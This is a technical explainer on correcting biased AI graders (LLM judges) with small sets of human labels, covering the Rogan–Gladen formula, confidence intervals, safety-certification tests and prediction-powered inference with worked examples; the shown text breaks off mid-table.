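# Correcting AI graders with small sets of human labels, and reusing the correction on new tasks and models

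## What is being corrected, and for what purpose

Developers measure how well an AI system performs by giving it a set of tasks and marking its outputs. A short program can check the answer to a sum or run tests on code, but an essay, a medical consultation or a market analysis needs a reader, and increasingly that reader is another AI model. A *grader* is an AI model that marks another system's outputs, also called an LLM (large language model) judge or an autorater. The grader receives the task, the output and instructions, often with a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain, and returns a mark.

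*Foundational Autoraters* (Vu, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) gathered 5.3 million human judgements to train graders at Google DeepMind. It sorted the marking tasks by what the grader has to return: a preference between two answers, a rating of one answer on a scale, a class such as yes or no, or free text. Pass or fail is the simplest case, and most of the mathematics of correction starts there. A preference can be treated as pass or fail if "pass" means that the first answer wins.

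Laboratories use AI graders because human grading is slow and expensive. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, experts from 44 occupations compared AI-made deliverables with a human professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that their best graders matched nonexpert human markers in several cases and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. They describe the human comparison as a small pilot and still urge benchmark developers to check a grader against domain experts before deploying it.

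### Error that averages out and error that does not

Averaging a grader's scores over many items cancels most of the random error, because random error raises scores about as often as it lowers them. Averaging doesn't remove systematic error, which shifts scores in one direction, no matter how many items are included.

Scoring the same item several times reveals the random part of a grader's error. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool of the same name that generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour, such as sycophancy, and has a grader score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues collected five scores for each of 50 transcripts. Claude models almost never changed their score, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal. Consistency is not evidence of accuracy, since a grader can give the same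 wrong score five times.

Several of the systematic errors are well known. Graders tend to prefer longer outputs. They also reward a particular style or certain keywords, beyond what the content merits. When a grader compares two answers, the order in which they appear can affect its choice. A lenient grader passes too much bad work. Many graders also favour outputs from their own model or its relatives. The British government's AI Security Institute lists length, style and model family among the biases that appear distinct from random noise, and concludes that evaluators must check a grader for the specific task.

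Suppose that half of a system's outputs are good, but a lenient grader passes 60% of all outputs. With 1,000 outputs, the usual 95% interval around the grader's pass rate runs from about 57% to 63%. With 100,000 outputs, the interval narrows to between 59.7% and 60.3%, but it is still centered on 60% rather than the true rate of 50%.

When marks are pass or fail, even random grading errors can bias the average. Errors on good outputs lower the pass rate and errors on bad outputs raise it, so they cancel only if both kinds are equally common. For example, if a grader flips one mark in ten at random and 90% of the outputs in a batch are good, it wrongly fails 9% of the batch and wrongly passes 1%. It therefore reports a pass rate of 82% instead of 90%.

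### The trusted set and the notation

Measuring the grader's lean requires a sample of items that have both a human label and the grader's mark. This sample is the *trusted set*, also called a calibration set, anchor set or oracle slice. It is usually small, while there may be many thousands of items with only the grader's mark.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the quantities that matter for pass-or-fail marks. In the notation used from here on:

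- θ, the true pass rate, is the share of outputs that the trusted humans would pass.
- p, the raw pass rate, is the share that the grader passes.
- Se, the sensitivity, is the share of truly good outputs that the grader passes.
- Sp, the specificity, is the share of truly bad outputs that the grader fails.
- J = Se + Sp − 1 sums up the grader's power to tell good from bad. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses.

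The definitions treat the human label as the truth, although human labels contain errors too. Counting outputs in the trusted set gives estimates of Se and Sp. If humans passed 100 of its outputs and the grader passed 90 of those, the estimate of Se is 0.9.

The running example is a grader with Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.7, so J = 0.6. Lee and colleagues also use these error rates. The grader marks 100 outputs, half of which are good.

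| | Humans pass | Humans fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Grader fails | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The grader passes 45 of the 50 good outputs and wrongly passes 15 of the 50 bad ones. The raw pass rate is 60% and the true one 50%. In general,

p = θ · Se + (1 − θ) · (1 − Sp) = (1 − Sp) + J · θ,

which for this grader gives p = 0.3 + 0.6θ. The size of the error therefore depends on the system under test as well as on the grader. If only 20% of the outputs are good, the grader reports 42%, which is 22 points too high. At θ = 0.75 the false passes and false fails cancel and the raw rate is exactly right. Above that point the sign turns, and a system with 90% good outputs gets 84%. A developer who improves a system from 20% to 90% would see a gain of 42 points where the true gain is 70.

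### What an agreement figure leaves open

In the table above the grader and the humans agree on 45 + 35 = 80 of the 100 outputs. An agreement of 80% is the sort of number that papers offer as a grader's credentials. It gives the sum of the false passes and the false fails, here 20 in 100. The error in the pass rate is their difference, and the same sum allows many differences. Each grader below agrees with the humans on 80% of a batch in which half of the outputs are good:

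| Se | Sp | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Macro-F1 | Raw pass rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 70% | +20 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 60% | +10 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 40% | −10 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 30% | −20 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Macro-F1 scores the grader separately on the "pass" and "fail" classes and averages the two. Researchers use these statistics because plain accuracy misleads when most marks fall in one class. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark that compared its grader with physicians on 50 random cases, gives this reason. If 90% of outputs are good, a grader that passes everything agrees with the humans 90% of the time but has a J of 0. Kappa and macro-F1 would be low for that grader, but they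 don't show whether a grader reads 10 points too high or 10 points too low.

Most published checks of graders nevertheless take this form. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of their 220 tasks because their grader could not grade them reliably. On the rest, the grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Their formula scores each comparison 0, 0.5 or 1 and takes the absolute difference between grader and human, which discards the direction of the disagreement. The gap of about five points makes the grader look like a slightly worse expert, but its disagreements may all lean the same way, whereas those among experts may cancel out. They also found weaker agreement on outputs from capable OpenAI models, and the grader itself runs on GPT-5.

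*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three chief physicians each judge 159 responses, and accepted the grader if it met either of two conditions. Its macro-F1 had to reach the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, or the 95% interval around its macro-F1 had to include the physicians' mean. The second condition creates the wrong incentive, because a smaller labelled set widens the interval and makes the condition easier to meet. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical benchmark, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items. It comes closer to what a correction needs because it reports a signed error as well as agreement. The signed error is the grader's score minus the physicians' settled score, so it shows whether the grader scores the models too high or too low.

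### Averages, rankings and single items

How much a grader's errors matter depends on what the marks are for.

If the goal is to estimate an average, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that a physician would accept, the grader can make many errors as long as false passes and false fails are equally common. Otherwise, the average needs a correction, even when the grader is right on most items.

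If the purpose is to rank systems, a grader's bias does no harm to the order as long as its error rates are the same for every system. Suppose 50% of system A's outputs are good and 70% of system B's are. The example grader reports 60% and 72%, which preserves the order but shrinks the gap from 20 points to 12, or J times its true size. Unequal error rates can reverse the order. Suppose 55% of system C's outputs are good, but its terse style makes the grader stricter, so that Sp is 0.9 on C's outputs while Se stays at 0.9. The grader then reports 54% for C and ranks it below A, although C is the better system.

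The most demanding use is to act on the probability attached to a single item. Many graders return a score between 0 and 1, and a developer may accept outputs that score 0.8 or above and send the rest to a person. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, state that for this use, about 80% of the cases that receive 0.8 must be correct. Scores with this property are *calibrated*. Errors on different items cannot offset each other here, because each item is decided separately.

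Graders often fail this test. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is right and the other subtly wrong, and asked each model how confident it was in its choice. GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of the pairs, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 39 points. Across the 14 models, the gap tended to widen as accuracy fell, from 12 points for the most accurate (77.4% right) to 74 points for the least accurate (20.3%). But models with similar accuracy can have different gaps. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 64.3% of the pairs and had a gap of 18 points, while a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 was right on 65.7% and had a gap of 27 points.

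### Why good ranking cannot vouch for good probabilities

Afrin and Shihab prove that a grader can order items well without having sound probabilities. The usual measure of ordering is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly drawn good output scores higher than a randomly drawn bad one, with a tie counting as half. A *score map* g is a function that turns a grader's score into an expected human label. If g is strictly increasing, a higher score always maps to a higher value and tied scores stay tied. Applying g to every score therefore leaves the AUROC unchanged, even though the scores themselves can change.

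A grader's probabilities can change a lot without changing its AUROC. For example, squaring the scores of a perfectly calibrated grader turns 0.8 into 0.64 and 0.5 into 0.25. The squared scores are wrong as probabilities, but they rank the outputs in the same order, so a user can't tell from AUROC whether a grader returns the calibrated scores or the squared ones.

Afrin and Shihab found the same separation in data. They used eight small open models as graders in eight kinds of task, with labels from fixed rules such as unit tests, and moved score maps from one task to another in 448 combinations. A simple increasing map left the average AUROC at 0.611, as the proof requires. It cut the Brier score, the mean squared gap between probability and outcome, by 0.147 from an average of 0.414. This is a large improvement, but the starting score was very poor, since answering 0.5 every time would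 score 0.25. The proof also implies that an increasing map cannot repair a grader that orders items badly, and 0.611 is not far above the 0.5 expected from random scores.

The result applies to the order of items, but not to the order of systems by average score. Suppose one system's two outputs score 0.5 and 0.5, and another's score 0.1 and 0.8. The averages are 0.5 and 0.45. Squaring the scores changes the averages to 0.25 and 0.325, so the second system now ranks higher. A ranking of systems by mean score therefore depends on the scale of the scores, which does not affect the AUROC.

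In Anthropic's check of its Bloom grader, for example, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 models as graders. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the scores, but Bloom's headline figure is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. A grader that gave a 7 wherever a human gave a 6 could keep a high correlation while inflating that share. Gupta and colleagues recognised this issue and sorted the scores into low, medium and high bands. They found the closest agreement in the low and high bands, and no systematic error in the few large disagreements. This is the right kind of check, but 40 transcripts across 12 behaviours leave only three or four for each.

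### Two questions

This report covers how a small trusted set can turn a grader's raw output into a sound estimate of a pass rate, an average score or the probability for one item. It also covers when a correction from one setting, the *source*, still holds in another, the *target*, where the batch, the model under test or the task has changed. Reusing a correction saves on human labels, which are the expensive part, but it can make an estimate worse. The example grader reads 10 points too high when half of the outputs are good. Suppose its owner subtracts 10 points from every later result. For a better system, with 90% good outputs, the same grader with the same Se and Sp reports 84%. Subtracting 10 points gives 74%, which increases the error from 6 points to 16.

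## Correcting a pass rate from the grader's known error rates

A correction built from Se and Sp avoids this problem. Se and Sp measure the grader's accuracy on good and bad outputs separately, so they can stay the same when the share of good outputs changes. The correction then adjusts to better and worse systems.

Recall that the raw pass rate is

p = (1 − Sp) + J · θ.

Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides and dividing by J gives the true rate:

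θ = (p + Sp − 1) / J.

The subtraction removes the passes that the grader would give even if every output were bad. The division is needed because the raw rate differs by only J, not 1, between a batch of all bad outputs and a batch of all good ones. For the example grader, with Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.7, a raw rate of 0.6 becomes (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.5. Raw rates of 0.42 and 0.84 become 0.2 and 0.9.

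The same algebra gives, for any grader, the true pass rate above which the raw rate switches from too high to too low. The error is p − θ = (1 − Sp) − (1 − J) · θ, which is zero at θ = (1 − Sp)/(1 − J), or 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for the example grader. This crossover is at 0.5 for a grader with equal error rates and higher for a lenient one, so a lenient grader overstates the pass rates of most of the systems it grades.

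Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening, where θ is the share of people who have a disease and p the share who test positive. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a health survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test was positive for 208 of 221 infected people and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people, for a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%. More than half of the positives were probably false, because when few people are infected, even a 3% false-positive rate can produce more false positives than true ones. Similarly, if a grader wrongly passes 3% of bad outputs, a large share of the passes it gives to a system that rarely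 succeeds can be wrong.

### Impossible estimates

If Se and Sp are right, the raw rate must lie between 1 − Sp and Se, apart from sampling error. For the example grader, that range is 30% to 90%. A raw rate outside the range gives an impossible corrected rate, such as −5% for a raw rate of 27% or 105% for a raw rate of 93%. This can happen by chance in a small sample. Edwards and colleagues point out that it can also mean that the error rates came from a validation study that doesn't fit the new data.

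The usual fix is to replace a negative estimate with 0 and an estimate above 1 with 1. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of review comments were similar. In the trusted set, its classifier had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Because it misclassified 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%) as similar, any raw rate below 3.2% gives a negative estimate, which the study set to 0.

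Clipping hides the problem when a grader gives every item the same mark. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader in a live customer-transaction system. The grader flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, so p = 1 and the corrected pass rate is Sp/J. That ratio is never below 1, whatever the values of Se and Sp, so clipping sets the estimate to 100% and the correction misses all 23 defects.

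### The confidence interval

The formula has three inputs, and each comes from a sample. Suppose that n items have only the grader's mark, and that the trusted set contains m₁ good items and m₀ bad ones. A small error in p changes the corrected rate by 1/J times as much. The multiplier for an error in Sp is (1 − θ)/J, since specificity matters only for bad outputs, and for an error in Se it is −θ/J. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, and the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

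[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J².

The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, the typical size of the sampling error. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate.

If the example grader has 100 good and 100 bad items in the trusted set and marks an unlimited number of other items, half of them good, the term with n vanishes. The remaining two terms are 0.25 × 0.21/100 and 0.25 × 0.09/100, which sum to 0.00075. Dividing by J² = 0.36 gives 0.00208, and the square root is 0.046. The interval runs from about 41% to 59%, and more AI grading can't make it narrower.

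Treating Se and Sp as exact would leave out all of this uncertainty. With 1,000 graded items, the standard error would appear to be 0.026 instead of 0.052, and with unlimited grading it would appear to be zero. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticised this practice in surveys of COVID-19. In the HIV example, the standard error is 0.037, larger than the estimate of 0.024, and about four-fifths of the variance comes from the validation study's 32 uninfected people.

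Lee and colleagues use a refined interval that Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel developed in 2014 for disease surveys. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind Se and to those behind Sp, and about two of each to the test batch. Without these additions, if the grader happened to make no mistakes on a small trusted set, its estimated error rate would be exactly zero. The method also shifts the centre of the interval slightly and cuts off anything outside 0 to 1. These refinements hardly change the result in the worked example, but they matter when there are few labels. Rogan and Gladen's interval also allows for the uncertainty in Se and Sp, but it performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*.

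### Simulations and a test on human votes

Lee and colleagues simulated the example grader with 1,000 test items and a trusted set of 100 good and 100 bad items, running 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true pass rates from 0 to 1. The usual interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the 21 rates. The corrected interval contained it in close to 95% of runs at every rate. The simulation used the same grader error rates for the trusted set and the test batch, so the result confirms the interval's arithmetic but does not show how real graders behave.

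Lee and colleagues' second test used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. They estimated the win rates of six models against randomly selected opponents. They had GPT-4.1-mini choose a winner for the same pairs of answers and treated the human votes as the truth. They split the pairs at random 100 times, with 10% as the trusted set and 90% as the test batch. The raw win rate was biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, depending on the model.

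The intervals were wide, with average lengths from 0.18 to 0.27. At a length of 0.27, an estimated win rate of 50% has an interval from about 37% to 63%. The test shows that the correction works on real grading errors, but it can't show whether the correction carries over to a new setting, because the trusted set and the test batch came from the same pool of votes.

The width of the intervals also affects rankings. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other graders and counted how often each method put all six models in the order that the human votes gave:

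| Grader | Share of pairs in the trusted set | Correct order, raw | Correct order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Without correction, Gemini 3 Flash never ranked the models correctly, so its errors must have differed between models. GPT-4.1 usually ranked them correctly without correction, and the correction made its ranking worse. Some models next to each other in the ranking were only about six points apart in human win rate, and noise in the estimates of Se and Sp was enough to swap them. With four times as many labels, the correction improved GPT-4.1's ranking too. A developer who needs only a ranking should therefore check whether the trusted set is large enough to separate the closest systems before applying the correction.

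### Why a weak grader ruins the estimate

The division by J turns a small error into a large one. If sampling error moves the raw rate by one point, the corrected rate moves by 1.7 points when J is 0.6 and by 10 points when J is 0.1. The table shows the effect for graders with Se = Sp, a trusted set of 100 good and 100 bad items, unlimited graded items and a true pass rate of 50%:

| Se and Sp | J | Standard error | 95% interval, in points |
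|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.017 | ±3 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.027 | ±5 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.047 | ±9 |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.081 | ±16 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.173 | ±34 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.352 | ±69 |

In the last row, the interval is wider than the range from 0 to 100%. The variance formula is also unreliable there, because it is accurate only when the error in J is small compared with J.

The method fails when J = 0, because the grader passes good and bad outputs at the same rate. This makes p the same for every system, and the formula divides by zero. When J is negative, the grader passes bad outputs more often than good ones. Edwards and colleagues note that the formula still works in this case, because a reliably wrong grader is as informative as a reliably right one.

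In practice, the correction is unreliable when J is too small to distinguish from zero using the trusted set. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The estimate of J was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25, and the interval for the corrected accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 1. Fiedler recommends reporting J with its interval before relying on any corrected figure.

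Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found the same weakness in Chatbot Arena data. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models and used 10% of the votes as the trusted set, about 40 to 50 labels per comparison. Their graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had J values between 0.14 and 0.46. The corrected 90% intervals always contained the true win rate, but mainly because they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, out of a possible 1.

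Although the correction removes bias, the corrected rate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one, as the veterinary epidemiologist Matthias Greiner showed in a 2003 analysis cited by Fiedler. For example, a grader with Se = Sp = 0.6 gives a pass rate of 52% for a system whose true rate is 60%. The raw figure is 8 points off, while the corrected figure has a standard error of about 17 points with 200 labels. But the raw figure isn't very informative either, because this grader gives a rate between 40% and 60% whatever the system's true rate.

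### When plain human labels do better

Anyone who can afford a trusted set could also use the labels directly. If humans label m randomly drawn outputs and pass a share θ of them, the variance of that share is θ(1 − θ)/m. Lee and colleagues asked when the corrected AI estimate has a smaller variance for the same number of human labels, assuming that AI grading is free and unlimited. For large m, it does so when

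θ(1 − θ) ≥ [ (1 − θ) · Sp(1 − Sp) + θ · Se(1 − Se) ] / J².

The example grader doesn't meet the condition at any value of θ. At θ = 0.5, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.42. With 200 labels, plain human evaluation has a standard error of 0.035, compared with 0.046 for the corrected estimate. Plain evaluation would need 120 labels to reach 0.046.

When Se and Sp are equal, the condition can hold only if both are at least 0.854. At 0.854, it holds only at θ = 0.5, and at 0.9, it holds for true rates between 17% and 83%. Systems with true rates near 0% or 100% are the hardest cases for the AI estimate, because their human labels vary little and even a small human sample is precise.

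Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, three versions of GPT-4.1 (including GPT-4.1-mini), and Gemini 3 Flash. None met the condition for any true rate, although stronger graders such as Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it when estimating GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences between answers, so whether a grader meets the condition depends on the task as well as the grader's general ability. The labels may explain some of the difficulty on Chatbot Arena. Each is a single user's vote, and a grader will sometimes disagree with a vote that other users would also have disputed.

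The condition applies to the Rogan–Gladen formula, not to AI grading in general. The formula uses the trusted set only to estimate Se and Sp. If the trusted set is a random sample of the outputs under test, the share of good outputs in it is also an estimate of θ, which the formula doesn't use. *Maximum likelihood* uses this information as well. It finds the values of θ, Se and Sp that make all the observed labels and marks most probable. Chen and colleagues' variance formula gives it a standard error of 0.028 for the example grader with 200 labels, which plain human evaluation would need 320 labels to match. The AI marks therefore add the equivalent of 120 human labels to the original 200. With enough labels, this estimate is never less precise than plain human evaluation, however weak the grader is.

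When the trusted set is small, maximum likelihood can settle on implausible error rates. To address this, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the trusted set to compute a range for each error rate, chosen to contain the true value with 75% probability, and then searches only within those ranges. In the paper's tests, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all items alike. When the method also estimated separate error rates for items on which the grader was more or less confident, the reduction reached about 30% compared with the best alternative. Restricting the search introduces some bias whenever a true error rate lies outside its range.

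The Rogan–Gladen formula has one advantage over these methods. It does not use the share of good outputs in the trusted set, so that share need not match the share in the batch being tested. A developer can choose how many good and bad items to label, and can apply the same Se and Sp to a batch with a different pass rate, provided the grader's error rates are the same there.

### Testing whether a failure rate is below a limit

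When deciding whether a system is safe enough to release, a yes or no can be more useful than an estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a yes-or-no test from the same error rates. Let f = 1 − θ be the true failure rate and α the highest acceptable one. The test starts by assuming that f is at least α, and certifies the system only if the data make that assumption implausible.

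The grader fails a share 1 − p = (1 − Se) + J · f of all outputs. A limit of α on the true failure rate therefore corresponds to a limit of

α′ = (1 − Se) + J · α

on the grader's failure rate. With the example grader and a limit of 10%, α′ is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 16%. A system just below 16% might have got there by luck, or the estimates of Se and Sp might be off. Feng and colleagues therefore subtract a safety margin:

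margin = 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + (1 − α)² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ].

The factor 1.645 keeps the chance of certifying a system exactly at the limit to about 5%. With 10,000 graded items and human labels on 100 good and 100 bad outputs, the margin is 4.5 points, so the grader must fail fewer than 11.5% of the items. A system with a true failure rate of 2.4% would pass only about half the time. Nearly all of the margin comes from uncertainty about Se, because at these failure rates most outputs are good and most of the failures the grader reports are false alarms. A direct test on 200 randomly drawn human labels would certify a system with a 6.5% failure rate about half the time, so here the AI grader makes it harder for a safe system to pass.

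Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which their test has more power than the direct one, meaning it wrongly holds back fewer safe systems. When the true failure rate equals the limit, this condition is the same as Lee and colleagues' condition for beating plain human evaluation. Both gains depend on the grader making few errors of either kind.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on two sets of toxic and hateful comments, with small language models as the systems tested, and on SafeRLHF, a set of prompts and answers with safety labels. The rate of false certificates stayed at about 5%. With a reliable grader, the test held back far fewer safe systems than direct human testing did, but with a poor grader it could do worse. Methods that correct by the grader's average error, the subject of the next section, usually had even more power, but none matched a version of the test given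 the exact values of Se and Sp. They call this difference the "Oracle Gap", which measures the power lost by estimating the error rates from a small trusted set.

Feng and colleagues describe the control of false certificates as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem allows the rate of false certificates to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as the numbers of good and bad labels grow. This matters most when failures are rare. If a system fails on 2% of outputs, a random trusted set of 200 will contain about four failures, too few to estimate Sp well. They acknowledge that their normal approximation is less precise in such cases and suggest using exact binomial bounds.

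### More than two grades

The correction also works for scales with more than two grades. A *confusion matrix* M replaces the two error rates and gives the probability of each AI grade for each human grade. If θ is now the list of true shares for all the grades, the expected shares of the AI grades are M · θ, so multiplying the observed shares by the inverse of M estimates the true shares. With two grades, this is the Rogan–Gladen formula. The correction can't be computed when M has no inverse, which with two grades happens when J = 0.

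Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that avoids extreme grades on a six-point scale for conference papers. It marked 1,000 papers, and a trusted set of 200 supplied the matrix. The table gives the average number of papers per grade over ten runs:

| | Strong reject | Reject | Weak reject | Weak accept | Accept | Strong accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50 | 150 | 300 | 250 | 200 | 50 |
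| Raw | 40 | 127 | 322 | 312 | 157 | 43 |
| Corrected | 54 | 150 | 280 | 265 | 195 | 57 |

Whether the correction helps depends on which figure the developer wants to report. The true number of papers with one of the top two grades is 250. The raw marks give 200 and the corrected marks give 252. But if the grades are scored from 1 to 6, the true and raw averages are both 3.55, because the grader's errors at the two ends of the scale cancel. The corrected average is 3.57, so the correction added only noise to the average.

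The number of error rates to estimate grows from 2 with two grades to 30 with six. A grade that humans give to 5% of papers would appear about ten times in a random trusted set of 200, and five error rates would have to be estimated from those ten papers. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades, or assuming that the grader is never off by more than a step or two, which sets most of the matrix to zero.

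## Correcting an average by the grader's mean error

The Rogan–Gladen formula rebuilds the true pass rate from two error rates. A simpler correction needs neither of them. It measures how far the grader's marks lie from the human labels on average, and shifts the grader's average by that amount. Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues published the method in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI. It has three steps:

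1. Average the grader's marks over the n items that have no human label.
2. For each of the m items in the trusted set, subtract the grader's mark from the human label. This difference is the *residual*. Average the residuals.
3. Add the two averages:

estimate = average mark + average residual.

A trusted set of 200 outputs, drawn at random from a batch in which half are good, typically contains 100 good outputs and 100 bad ones. The example grader (Se = 0.9, Sp = 0.7) typically fails 10 of the good outputs and passes 30 of the bad ones. With a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, the residual (human label minus grader label) is +1 on 10 items, −1 on 30 and 0 on the other 160. The average residual is −20/200, or −10 percentage points, and adding it to the raw pass rate of 60% gives 50%. The same steps work for marks on a scale of 1 to 10, as long as the humans and the grader use the same scale.

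### Why the grader's quality doesn't matter for bias

The average mark has an expected value of p. If the trusted set is a random sample of the same outputs, the average residual has an expected value of θ − p, so the corrected estimate has an expected value of θ, whatever the values of Se and Sp. Even a grader that marks by coin toss gives an estimate that is right on average, though noisy. A grader that passes everything has an average mark of 1, and adding the average residual gives the share of the trusted set that the humans passed. In the customer-transaction system described earlier, the grader flagged no defects and the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed at 100%, whereas this correction would have given the pass rate from the human labels.

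This correction requires the human-labeled outputs to be a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. The mean residual equals (1 − J) · θ − (1 − Sp), so it changes with the share of good outputs even when the grader's error rates stay fixed. This is why subtracting a fixed 10 points failed for the better system in the earlier example. The Rogan–Gladen formula remains valid when the share of good outputs changes, provided the error rates stay fixed.

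Items can have different chances of being sampled, as long as the evaluator knows those chances. Platforms such as Chatbot Arena often use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next, for instance to separate two closely ranked models. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) extend the correction to such data by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability with which the platform chose that pair of models, so that frequently chosen pairs don't dominate the ranking. They also prove that when the grader is imperfect, the platform must keep some random sampling for its intervals to stay valid.

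### How many labels the grader is worth

With unlimited grading, the average mark has no sampling error, and all the uncertainty comes from the residuals. The variance of a single residual is

(1 − θ)(1 − Sp) + θ(1 − Se) − (p − θ)².

The first two terms add up to the share of items on which grader and human disagree. For the example grader, the variance is 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19, compared with θ(1 − θ) = 0.25 for a human label on its own. Dividing each variance by the 200 labels and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.031 with the correction and 0.035 from the human labels alone.

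The *effective number of labels* also measures the gain. It is the number of human labels that plain human evaluation would need for the same precision. Here it is 200 × 0.25/0.19, or about 263, so the grader's marks add the equivalent of about 63 human labels, no matter how many marks there are.

The gain can also be negative. If 90% of the outputs are good, a human label has a variance of only 0.09, because nearly all the labels are the same. The example grader still disagrees with the humans on 12% of items, and the residual has a variance of 0.116. The corrected estimate from 200 labels is then only as precise as a plain average of 155 labels, so the evaluator would get a more precise estimate by averaging the 200 labels and ignoring the grader.

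### A weight on the grader's marks

Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic addressed this problem later in 2023 with a version called PPI++. It multiplies the grader's marks by a weight λ wherever they appear. The estimate can then be written as

estimate = human pass rate in the trusted set + λ · (grader's pass rate on the unlabelled items − grader's pass rate on the trusted set).

In this form, the estimate starts from the human pass rate on the trusted set, and the grader's pass rates are used to adjust for chance differences between that set and the rest of the batch. Suppose humans pass 52.5% of the trusted set, and the grader passes 64% of it but only 60% of the rest. The trusted set then probably has a slightly higher share of good outputs than the whole batch. With λ = 1, the plain correction, the estimate drops by the full four points to 48.5%. With λ = 0.625, it drops by 2.5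 points to 50%. With λ = 0, the grader has no effect. The two grader pass rates have the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance.

The variance per label depends on the weight. With unlimited grading it is

θ(1 − θ) − 2λ · θ(1 − θ)J + λ² · p(1 − p),

which for the example grader at θ = 0.5 is 0.25 − 0.30λ + 0.24λ². The minimum is at

λ = θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)] = 0.15/0.24 = 0.625,

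where the variance is about 0.156. The weight has a plain meaning. Of the 60 outputs in 100 that the grader passes, 45 are good (75%), and of the 40 that it fails, 5 are good (12.5%). A pass therefore raises the chance that an output is good by 62.5 points, not by 100. The plain correction treats it as 100, which is why it overreacts.

The table compares the methods for 200 randomly drawn labels, the example grader and unlimited graded items:

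| Method | Standard error, θ = 0.5 | Effective labels | Standard error, θ = 0.9 | Effective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.035 | 200 | 0.021 | 200 |
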